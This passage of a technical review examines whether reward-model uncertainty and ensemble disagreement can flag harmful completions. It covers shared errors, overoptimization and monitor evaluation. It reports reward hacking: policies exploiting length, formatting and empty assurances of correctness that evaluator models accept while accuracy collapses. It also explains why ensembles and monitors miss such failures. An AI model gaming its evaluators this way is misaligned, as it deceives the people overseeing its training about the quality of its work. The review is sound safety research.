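The confident-and-wrong rate needs to be read alongside the confident-and-right rate, because a large enough k makes both zero. *RewardUQ* combines them in a ranking score. With w as the share of pairs ranked correctly, the version it uses is

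ranking score = (confident and right) / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

For the table above, the score is 0.50/0.84 − 0.04/0.36, or 0.48. A reward model with the same accuracy that was confident in every ranking would make 200 confident errors and still score 0.40. A very cautious one, confident about 200 right rankings and 4 wrong ones, would score only 0.23, despite making far fewer confident errors. The score may suit someone choosing a general-purpose method, but a developer worried about missed harm needs the confident-and-wrong rate.

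### An early negative result

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found only a weak relation between uncertainty and error. They trained ensembles of reward models to compare summaries of Reddit posts, starting from language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new random output layer. They then fine-tuned each copy in full, giving each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 at random so that the members learned from different halves of the data.

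To avoid the problem of noisy raters, they trained a reward model, the oracle, on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They used the oracle to label the training data for the ensembles, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. They measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and uncertainty as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

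The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and rose to 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 no relation. If uncertainty and error were jointly normal, the more uncertain of two randomly chosen pairs would have the larger error about 58% of the time at a correlation of 0.25 and about 62% at 0.36. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, so an ensemble can have good calibration even when its uncertainty is a poor warning signal for error.

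Gleave and Irving also used uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label. If ensemble members disagree where they lack knowledge, labelling the pairs with the most disagreement should improve the reward model faster than labelling random ones. They used each selection rule to choose 4,096 human comparisons, one at a time from random batches of 16. Choosing the pair with the highest variance did not significantly beat random choice, and neither did two other uncertainty-based rules.

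Gleave and Irving suspect they got this result because the ensemble members, which all came from one pretrained model, were too similar. They didn't test this by pretraining several models, but Eisenstein and colleagues later succeeded with different pretraining seeds, which fits the explanation. Training members on different halves of the data made no significant difference. Since the correlation between uncertainty and error grew with the number of members, Gleave and Irving speculate that an ensemble of thousands might do well enough. They also tested only summarisation, where the pairs may all be about equally informative to label.

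Later labelling experiments have had mixed results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models with up to 7 billion parameters and included a harmlessness dataset. Selecting data by uncertainty didn't consistently beat random selection on how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in general ability when the fragile Gemma-2B model was trained for harmlessness. However, the selection method chose prompts on which the language model's output was least predictable, and then answer pairs with a large gap in implicit reward, rather than using ensemble disagreement.

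*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble of heads and needed as little as one-sixth of the labelled data to match or beat standard ways of building a dataset. But its best rules selected pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and these beat a rule that selected for uncertainty alone. How well uncertainty works for choosing what to label is at best an indirect test of whether it tracks error, since the pairs with the largest errors aren't necessarily the most useful for training.

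### Comparing estimators on newer models

*RewardUQ* tested four estimators with much larger models. It trained them on three preference datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000), and evaluated them on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons for reward models. Some runs started from Qwen 3 general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained further on about 26 million preference pairs.

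| Estimator | Design | Largest model | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | One linear head on a frozen transformer | 32 billion | Highest in most settings, but low when starting from Qwen 3 |
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on a frozen transformer | 32 billion | Above Laplace on UltraFeedback, but low when starting from Qwen 3 |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters, each with its own head | 4 billion | Above both frozen-transformer methods when starting from Qwen 3 |
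| Dropout | 20 random masks on a DPO-trained model | 4 billion | Above both frozen-transformer methods when starting from Qwen 3 |

The choice of estimator mattered less than the size and starting point of the model. Starting from a Skywork reward model raised accuracy and the confident-and-right rate, especially for the two methods that leave the transformer frozen. But these two methods treat the embedding as fixed, so a mistake the Skywork model learned from its 26 million pairs may not produce any uncertainty.

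Larger models brought diminishing returns, with the confident-and-wrong rate falling more slowly than the confident-and-right rate rose. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence in larger models. The paper plots these rates but doesn't list exact values that could serve as benchmarks. Calibration was mostly good, with an ECE below 0.10 and a bound error below 0.04. The clearest exception was the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, where the bound error rose sharply.

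Comparisons of confidence between the estimators also depend on the multiplier k, which was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout but 0.5 for Laplace. The version of Laplace used here already understates uncertainty where data are plentiful (see the last section). The small multiplier narrows its intervals further, which makes confident rankings more common, both right and wrong.

The results reveal almost nothing about safety specifically, because *RewardUQ* averages its measures over all four RewardBench categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) without reporting safety separately. The average could hide a serious problem in safety. For example, if the confident-and-wrong rate were 2% in the other three categories and 14% in safety, the average would be only 5%.

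### Keeping the least uncertain half

Pan and colleagues, who proposed the quantile method, tested whether errors shrink when they keep only the least uncertain half of the completions. Their models predict numerical ratings instead of choices between pairs. The ratings are for helpfulness in the HelpSteer dataset, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the mean squared error on the kept half, with R² in brackets. R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true ratings in that half, so an R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect.

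| Half kept | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.611 (0.357) | 1.481 (0.563) | 0.173 (0.850) |
| Least uncertain by dropout | 0.437 (0.369) | 0.949 (0.607) | 0.073 (0.863) |
| Least uncertain by ensemble | 0.433 (0.395) | 0.473 (0.632) | 0.110 (0.881) |
| Least uncertain by quantiles | 0.387 (0.543) | 0.383 (0.794) | 0.013 (0.985) |

The half kept by each method has a lower error than the random half, and the quantile method has the lowest error throughout. Some of the improvement comes from selecting completions with similar ratings, for which even a crude guess would have a smaller error. On HelpSteer, dropout reduces the squared error by 28% but hardly changes R², which implies that the variance of the true ratings is about 27% lower in the kept half than in the random half. Dropout has therefore mostly selected completions with similar ratings. For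 the ensemble on UltraFeedback, the error falls by 68% and the variance by 62%. Similar ratings explain less of the quantile method's improvement, because on HelpSteer its error falls by 37% and the variance by only 11%.

Each method also trains its own predictor, so a lower error may come from better predictions as well as better selection. Comparing each method's error on its least uncertain half with its error on a random half would separate the two effects.

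Of these results, the one on PKU-SafeRLHF comes closest to testing harm, and the quantile method's error there is 92% lower than the random half's. But these models were trained on severity ratings, so they are more like cost models than ordinary reward models, and the result leaves open the problem of harmful completions that people like.

Pan and colleagues test their method only on predicting existing ratings, although they claim in the abstract that it reduces reward hacking. They give a formula for using their uncertainty estimate in reinforcement learning and work through an example with four replies to one prompt, but they report no results from a language model trained this way and leave that evaluation to future work. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that uncertainty tracks error on ordinary completions, but not that using it prevents overoptimization.

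### Completions produced by optimisation

None of these tests used completions from a language model optimised against the reward model being tested. Those completions are harder to score accurately, partly because optimisation selects for high scores, which are more likely to be overestimates.

The highest-scoring completion tends to have a score that is too high, even when every uncertainty is correct. Suppose that true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that each score is the true quality plus an independent normal error, also with a standard deviation of 1. An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the score then contains the true quality 95% of the time. But if we draw 100 completions and keep the one with the highest score, that score is too high by about 1.8 on average, and the same interval contains the true quality only about 60% of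 the time. Moving every score toward the average by the right amount would correct this simple case, but that amount depends on the sizes of the errors, which may differ for unusual completions.

Optimisation can also make a fault common even if it is too rare to appear in a held-out test. Suppose one completion in 10,000 has a fault that the reward model confidently overrates, giving that completion a score 1 higher than all the others. A test set of 1,000 pairs has 2,000 completions and an 82% chance of containing none with the fault. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, setting β to 0.1 multiplies the odds of such a completion by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The faulty completions would then make up 69% of the output. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* assumes that a function of uncertainty bounds the error, which is a much stronger claim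 than a correlation can support. A correlation can be high despite a few confident errors, and optimisation may make those errors common.

The optimised completions may also be unlike anything in the test set. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) notes that ordinary reward models generalise poorly to inputs outside their training distribution. A good result on familiar pairs doesn't show that uncertainty rises enough on unfamiliar ones to compensate for the reward model's larger errors there. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe distribution shift during policy optimisation may make their own estimates less reliable.

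Penalising uncertainty creates a further problem, because the policy then gains most from completions with a high score and low uncertainty. Some of these completions are good, but others are bad ones that the reward model overrates with low uncertainty, so the penalty does not deter them.

A developer therefore needs to repeat the four-cell test during optimisation. One way is to pair completions from the optimised policy with completions from the reference policy, at several values of n or β, and have people or a gold reward model judge each pair. If the confident-and-wrong rate rises as optimisation gets stronger, the uncertainty estimate is failing on the completions where it is most needed, even if it did well on the held-out pairs.

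## Errors that every reward model in an ensemble shares

An ensemble is confident but wrong when all its reward models make the same mistake. Disagreement can therefore help detect a missed harm only when some of the models miss it and others don't.

### Equally accurate models that choose differently

Eisenstein and colleagues compared their 25 reward models for each task and size, built from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds, to measure how much the members of an ensemble differ. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. The models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries, 69.2% on the conversations and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

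Optimisation revealed differences that did not appear in this test. In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and other reward models scored its choice. The selecting model scored the summary 2.21 points above an average one. Models with the same pretraining seed scored it 1.96 points above average, and models with a different pretraining seed scored it only 1.68 points above. So part of the apparent gain was the selecting model's error, and models with the same pretraining seed shared more of that error.

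Agreement also fell during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the two reward models had different pretraining seeds. Disagreement rose as the language model moved away from familiar text, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use it as a warning.

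Ensembles improved the results. The table compares the average single reward model with ensembles of five, which use the plain mean of their members' scores. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the output beats the reference policy's output, according to a larger reward model. The last two columns show that larger model's average score after reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models.

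| Reward used | Summaries, best of 64 (win rate) | Conversations, best of 32 (win rate) | Conversations, β = 0.05 (score) | Conversations, β = 0.025 (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning only | 87.3% | 80.5% | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.03 | −0.35 |

Halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 allowed stronger optimisation, and quality fell with all three rewards, so all three led to overoptimisation. The ensemble whose members had different pretraining lost much less quality than the others.

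The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single models. But PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores had, which suggests that the larger model did share some of the errors it was meant to detect.

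### Hacks that no ensemble stopped

The researchers then looked for ways in which the optimised outputs had come to differ from both the reference policy's outputs and the preference data. They found five, and the ensembles with different pretraining prevented none of them.

About 8% of conversational replies in the preference data used a particular list format, and raters had preferred and rejected such replies about equally often. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of replies used the format, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. The factual summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because this avoided numerical errors.

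None of these habits is dangerous, and the study did not measure harm. But they show that a language model's outputs can differ greatly from its training data while the reward models still agree on how to score them.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these shared errors to how ensembles extrapolate. Earlier work had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for inputs near the boundary between classes, but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data. Optimisation pushes the language model's outputs away from that data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

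Reward models in an ensemble can share an error even when their disagreement rises. Suppose raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and five reward models learned to add 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 points per extra word. For a summary 10 words longer than usual, the average bonus is 0.2. For one 200 words longer, it is 4, and the models' standard deviation is only 0.3. Disagreement and the undeserved bonus have both grown twentyfold. The models add nearly the same bonus per word because they learned it from the same data, which didn't show at what length the bonus should stop growing.

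Eisenstein and colleagues think dropout may have the same weakness. The Laplace approximation on a linear head would do no better in this example, because its standard deviation for a single feature is also proportional to the feature's size.

### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a general account of this problem. In a simple version, with prompt offsets already removed, member m's score is

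r_m(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x, y) + u_m(x, y)

Here q is the completion's true quality, c is the error that all members share, and u_m is member m's own error. Both errors average to zero over the candidate completions for a prompt, and each u_m is independent of c and of the other members' own errors.

Averaging the M scores gives

r̄ = q + c + ū

where ū is the average of the members' own errors. These partly cancel, so ū shrinks as M grows. The shared error c is the same in every term and survives intact. Subtracting the mean from each member's score, which is the first step in computing disagreement, gives

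r_m − r̄ = u_m − ū

Both the true quality and the shared error have dropped out. In terms of variances,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/M

expected squared disagreement = Var(u)

The second line uses the standard deviation with M − 1 in the denominator, as in the earlier formula for ensembles. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces.

An ensemble whose members disagree more can still have a more accurate mean score. For example, if five reward models share an error with variance 1 and each also has its own error with variance 0.01, their disagreement is about 0.1, but their mean score is typically off by 1. If they instead share no error and each has its own error with variance 1, their disagreement rises to about 1, but their mean score is typically off by only 0.45.

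Disagreement can be somewhat more informative than the independence assumption implies. If unfamiliar completions tend to have larger shared and individual errors, disagreement is an indirect sign of the shared ones. Something like this may explain the weak positive correlation between uncertainty and error that Gleave and Irving found. But disagreement is only a useful sign when the two kinds of error occur together, and hacks like the list format show that they don't always.

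### How many members an ensemble is worth

The same decomposition shows how little a larger ensemble can add. Let σ² be the total error variance of one member, Var(c) + Var(u), and let ρ be the share of it that comes from the shared error. This ρ is also the correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the mean score's error becomes

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M) = σ² / M_eff, where M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

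M_eff, the effective number of members, is the number of independent members whose average would be as accurate as the ensemble's. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers.

If the members' errors have a correlation ρ of 0, five members are equivalent to five independent models. If ρ is 0.65, five members are equivalent to only 5/3.6, or 1.39, independent models, and a hundred are equivalent to 100/65.35, or 1.53. The limit at that correlation is 1/0.65, or 1.54, however many members the ensemble has. Increasing the ensemble from five members to a hundred reduces the typical error only from 0.85σ to 0.81σ.

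Afrin and Shihab got the value of 0.65 from a rough fit to the scores of two reward models on 120 prompts, and they warn against taking it as the true amount of shared error. They had to measure error against a third, stronger reward model. Whenever that third model is wrong, the other two appear to be wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, which looks exactly like a shared error. In another test, four reward models built on three different families of language model counted as about 1.5 independent models, but the same caveat applies.

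### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that a developer cannot find the shared error from the members' scores without further assumptions or outside information.

Choose any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the candidate completions for a prompt. Now imagine a second world in which every completion's true quality is q + h instead of q, and its shared error is c − h instead of c. Each member's score in the second world is

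(q + h) + (c − h) + u_m = q + c + u_m

which is the same as in the first. Every score is identical, so every mean, every disagreement and every correlation between members' scores is identical too. Nothing a developer can compute from the scores will distinguish the two worlds.

If five reward models all give a completion a score of 3, that score may be correct. The completion may also deserve a −1 because it contains dangerous advice, in which case all five models overrated it by 4. Adding a sixth model that makes the same mistake doesn't help show which is true. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can do that, such as a human judgment or a test of whether an answer is correct.

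Outside evidence also contains errors. A single noisy judge of quality inflates the estimate of shared error without changing the disagreement between ensemble members, as with the third reward model above. Afrin and Shihab show that using two judges can remove this inflation if the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The developer computes each member's error relative to each judge, then takes the covariance between the two versions, so the judges' own noise doesn't add to the estimate. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean score's error was 0.625, using one very noisy judge gave an estimate of 1.63, and using two gave 0.62.

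Finding two such judges is harder. On maths problems, the rankings from two outside reward models of different families had a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so they had a slight tendency to rank completions in opposite orders. Harm usually has to be judged on open-ended prompts, where no reference answer shows which judge is right.

### How search exploits a shared error

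A shared error does more damage under optimisation than its average size suggests, because best-of-n selects the highest-scoring completions. Afrin and Shihab give a bound on this damage.

Write v for the variance of the mean score's error, σ²/M_eff. The chosen completion's error can't be larger than the largest error among the n candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, then for any positive number t,

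expected largest error ≤ (log n)/t + t·v/2

This follows from replacing the maximum of n exponentials with their sum. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log n / v), which gives

expected overstatement of the chosen completion ≤ √(2v log n)

The chosen completion must also score at least as high as the truly best candidate. If its quality is lower, the difference between their errors must be at least as large as the quality gap, so the expected loss of quality is at most twice the same quantity.

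The table applies the first bound to best-of-32, in units of one member's typical error σ.

| Members | Bound if errors are independent | Bound if ρ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 2.23 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 2.13 |

A large ensemble nearly eliminates the problem when its members' errors are independent, but when the errors are correlated, a hundredth member adds almost nothing and search still finds outputs that all the members overrate. These results are upper bounds on the overstatement. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

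The assumption about tails is a serious restriction for rare harms. Suppose that all members overrate one completion in 10,000 by 1 point, make no other errors, and would otherwise score every candidate the same. The variance of this error is only 0.0001, so the formula gives an overstatement of 0.04 for n = 10,000. The expected overstatement is actually 0.63, because there is a 63% chance that the candidates include at least one such completion, and best-of-n then chooses it. The formula fails because this error has a much heavier tail than a normal distribution. A low variance, or a low correlation between members, is therefore no evidence against a rare shared failure.

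Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and their distribution keeps the same kind of tail after each step. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning may break this condition, because repeatedly training the language model against the ensemble could move it to completions where the scores are no longer calibrated.

### An audit of ways to combine scores

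Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the way a developer combines scores matters in practice. They used five reward models: three based on DeBERTa (an older, smaller type of language model), one on Gemma-2B and one on Mistral-7B. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school maths problems. Each problem has a known solution, so they measured an answer's true quality by whether it was correct.

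Six rules were then used to choose among the 32 answers to each of the 120 test problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The plain mean chose a correct answer for 12 problems. The worst-case rule, an uncertainty penalty and a rule that gave less weight to correlated members each did so for 13, a method designed to model common causes of error for 11, and the best single reward model for 9. The 95% interval for the one-problem advantage over the mean runs from about two fewer correct answers to five more, so no rule clearly beat the plain mean.

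Using the mean score of all five models got 2.8 percentage points more problems right than using an average single model, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. This fits the decomposition, in which averaging removes the errors particular to each model but no reweighting of the same scores can correct the errors they all share.

The audit can't rule out a modest benefit from the more cautious rules. It covers one task and one generator, which solved only about 3% of the problems, and it tested selection among fixed candidates rather than model training. It also measured correctness in mathematics, where shared errors may differ greatly from those in judging harm.

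### Correlated judges

Larger and newer models make correlated errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge the same items from four datasets. Three datasets were about what a short text implies and had 100 human answers per item, and the fourth was RewardBench. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges on the first three datasets and 1.99 on RewardBench, by the formula for the effective number of members.

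The judges' unanimous verdicts are the closest parallel to a score on which the models in an ensemble agree. On one dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Disagreement was still a useful signal, because the error rate on the remaining items was 37%. But a filter that passed every unanimous answer would have let through hundreds of times as many errors as a developer assuming independent errors might have expected.

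Some of this correlation reflects items that are hard for everyone. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, although the same pool of annotators supplied the reference answers. But difficulty accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap on that dataset between the judges' majority vote, which was right 72% of the time, and the 94% predicted for independent judges with the same error rates. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. The standard methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset, except for one unstable method that did better on RewardBench but worse than a simple majority elsewhere.

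Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlations between pairs of members' errors, even when known precisely, don't determine how often all the members fail together. For example, three members might each be wrong on half of all completions, with each pair wrong together on a quarter, so that no two members' errors are correlated. These numbers fit a case where all three are wrong on a quarter of completions and exactly one is wrong on the rest. They also fit a case where none is wrong on a quarter of completions and exactly two are wrong on the rest, so that all three never fail together.

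Chen measured joint failure in 67 language models from 21 providers, including leading models of 2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on 2.1%. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of models but underestimated joint failure by more as the group grew, which would be expected if every model fails on a few problems for a common reason. With only 17 such problems, the size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

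Shared errors also depended on the form of the question. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, every model got the same 10 wrong. These models were answering questions rather than scoring answers, so the figures don't apply directly to reward models, but they suggest caution about estimating joint failure from multiple-choice tests.

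Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show what can happen when a language model trains for a long time against several evaluators. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths without using the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". With one evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in longer runs it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

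Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model in training and three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The model had found patterns of argument that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. A penalty for disagreement between evaluators, which the experiment did not include, might have delayed the collapse, but it could not have prevented it if the evaluators accepted the empty arguments about equally. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse.

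### Whether more diverse members would help

One objection is that the ensembles were not diverse enough. The formulas support this in principle, because a lower correlation ρ raises the effective number of members and reduces the error that search can exploit. Kohli calculates that lowering the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, up from 2.2.

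The best direct evidence for using more diverse models in an ensemble comes from varying the pretraining seed. In best-of-64 summarisation, the summaries picked by a single reward model lost to the reference policy's on 14.7% of prompts on average. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds cut this rate by about a seventh, and one with different pretraining seeds cut it by about a third. Chen also found that voting among three different models of similar accuracy beat voting among three answers from the single best model by 2.7 percentage points on average, though on a second benchmark the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

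Choosing models from different developers is a poor substitute for measuring how their errors correlate. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different families (0.44 against 0.39), and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The four evaluators in the maths experiment also came from four different developers.

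Diversity can also reduce accuracy. When Chen combined models of unequal quality, a majority vote among three did worse on average than the best of the three. The gap was 10 percentage points on the harder benchmark. A developer who adds a weak reward model just because it disagrees with the others may get more disagreement and worse scores.

More diverse members seem to reduce overoptimization, but no ensemble described here was diverse enough to stop it. A developer would also need to measure the correlation between members on optimized completions.

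### Where shared errors about harm could come from

The errors in these studies concern length, formatting, inference and mathematics. None tested whether reward models share errors about harm. The likely causes of shared error could all apply to errors about harm too, and addressing them would require different kinds of diversity.

One cause is shared preference data. If raters compared few dangerous completions, or recorded the wrong choice for some of them, every member trained on those comparisons inherits the problem. Wrong labels will probably make the members agree, since they all learn the same mistake. Where comparisons are missing, members may disagree, or they may all rely on a familiar feature, such as the clear numbered steps in the earlier poison example. Training members on different random samples of one dataset does little about either problem, because a comparison that nobody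 collected is missing from every sample. Datasets that different teams collected for different purposes would help more.

Training each reward model on a separate dataset would not help if the raters all miss the same harms. A rater without medical training may prefer a fluent reply that recommends a dangerous dose to a hesitant reply that recommends a safe one, and the raters who labelled the other datasets may do the same. Raters could also favour code that runs correctly but contains a security flaw, or flattery that users enjoy. Members would have to be trained on ratings from people who can recognise the harm, such as doctors or security experts, before their scores could differ because of it.

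Reward models trained on good labels can still all miss a harm if they share the same pretraining. If the members share a transformer that gives nearly the same embedding to a harmless reply and to a harmful one in coded language, their scores can't separate the two. Different pretraining seeds reduce the problem, but the models that Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained were all trained on random samples of the same collection of web text. If that collection contained almost no examples of the coded language, all five transformers could fail to detect it, and the ensemble would give the harmful reply the same good score as the harmless one, with little disagreement between members.

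## Testing uncertainty as a detector of harmful completions

A developer can test whether reward models share too many of their errors about harm for disagreement between them to be a useful warning. The test uses completions with harm labels that were not used to train the reward models. The developer scores each completion with the reward models, computes the uncertainty of its scores, and checks whether uncertainty tends to be higher for harmful completions than for harmless ones.

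*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes two datasets with suitable labels. BeaverTails contains question-answer pairs that people have sorted into categories of harm. PKU-SafeRLHF has two replies to each prompt, with separate labels for which is more useful and which is safer. A developer could train an ensemble on the usefulness labels alone and then test whether disagreement among its members identifies the unsafe replies. This would imitate the hardest case, in which people like a harmful reply.

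The developer should report the result for all harmful completions and again for missed harms. Identifying missed harms requires deciding what counts as a good score. One sensible choice is to run best-of-n and label the winners, because users would see those completions.

### Why one overall figure can mislead

The usual measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful completions that the detector flags against the share of harmless ones it flags, at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful completion has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

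An AUROC for all harmful completions is an average over them, so it mostly reflects the most common kind of harm. A reward model trained on reasonable data will confidently score most harmful completions low. In this illustrative table, those completions are 95% of the harmful ones, and the ones the model misses are the other 5%. Both groups are compared with the same harmless completions.

| Illustrative detector | AUROC for harm with low scores | AUROC for missed harm | Pooled AUROC |
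|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Detector A looks worse than chance in the pooled figure, though only it helps catch harmful completions that would otherwise be missed. Detector B looks excellent because it flags completions that best-of-n would not have selected anyway.

The harmless completions in the comparison should also have high scores. If the test includes thousands of garbled replies with low scores and high uncertainty, they will count as false alarms that would never arise in use.

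### When harm is rare

Even a detector that helps identify missed harms can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 completions with high reward scores, 30 are harmful. The ensemble members disagree about ten of these and all give the other 20 high scores. If the developer flags the most uncertain 2%, or 2,000 completions, the flags catch at best the ten harmful completions the members disagree about, and the other 1,990 are false alarms.

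| | Before flagging | After flagging 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harms caught | 0 of 30 | 10 of 30 (recall 33%) |
| Flags that are harmful | none made | 10 of 2,000 (precision 0.5%) |
| Harm rate among unflagged completions | 0.030% | 0.020% |

Flagging 2,000 completions at random would catch 0.6 harmful ones on average, so this detector does about 17 times better than chance. It still raises 199 false alarms for each harmful completion it catches, and it misses two-thirds of the harmful completions. If the 20 it misses are spread evenly among the unflagged completions, flagging another 8,000 would catch only one or two more.

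The AUROC is a poor measure of this performance. It is 0.66 if the 20 unflagged harms are spread evenly across the unflagged completions. If they all lie in the less uncertain half of the completions, it falls to 0.50, which suggests a useless detector, even though the 2,000 flags still catch the same ten harms. A developer who can check only 2% of completions needs to know the recall at 2%.

Precision depends heavily on how common harm is in the test set. This detector flags a third of the missed harms and 2% of the harmless completions. On a test set that is half harmful, the same rates would give a precision of 94% instead of 0.5%. Public test sets can be close to that balance. The Safe-RLHF test set used in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) has 534 unsafe replies out of 1,000. Recall and the false-alarm rate can carry over from such a set if its harms resemble those that occur in deployment,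 but the developer must recalculate precision for the rate of harm there.

Missed harms are so rare that measuring recall precisely also takes a lot of labelling. With only 30 missed harms, a recall of one-third has a 95% interval from about 19% to 51%, and finding the 30 could mean labelling all 100,000 completions. Labelling every flagged completion and a random sample of the rest takes less work, but a sample of 5,000 unflagged completions would contain only about one harm. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with detectors that examine a language model's output. Stronger safety training made harmful outputs rarer but also harder to detect, and results became sensitive to noise and class imbalance. The study also found that judging a model by one reply per prompt underestimates its vulnerability, because the harm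 may appear in only some of the replies. A developer looking for missed harms should therefore draw several completions for each prompt.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

Uncertainty can be compared with other ways to detect harmful completions. The simplest is to use the reward score itself: among completions with acceptable scores, the developer could flag the lowest-scoring ones. Another is to use a harm classifier, a model trained on harm labels. Each of the three methods can catch more harmful completions by flagging more completions overall, so a fair comparison sets each threshold to give the same number of false alarms.

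*Certifiable Safe RLHF* shows why a detector must also be tested on safe replies. It tested the cost model from the earlier Safe-RLHF project, which flagged all 534 unsafe replies but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A detector that flagged every reply would have caught all the unsafe ones too. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival cost model, and a different threshold might have made the older one look much better.

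Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations to decide whether a prompt is harmful. They compared these monitors with a baseline that counted the model's refusal as a flag, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusal caught 32%. However, the gain followed the model's decision to refuse, and some of it came from refusals in unusual words, which the researchers' phrase-matching rule had counted as answers. Monitors that read the activations at the end of the user's instruction were largely independent of refusal, but in all 15 models the original monitor of this type ranked harm worse than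 a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

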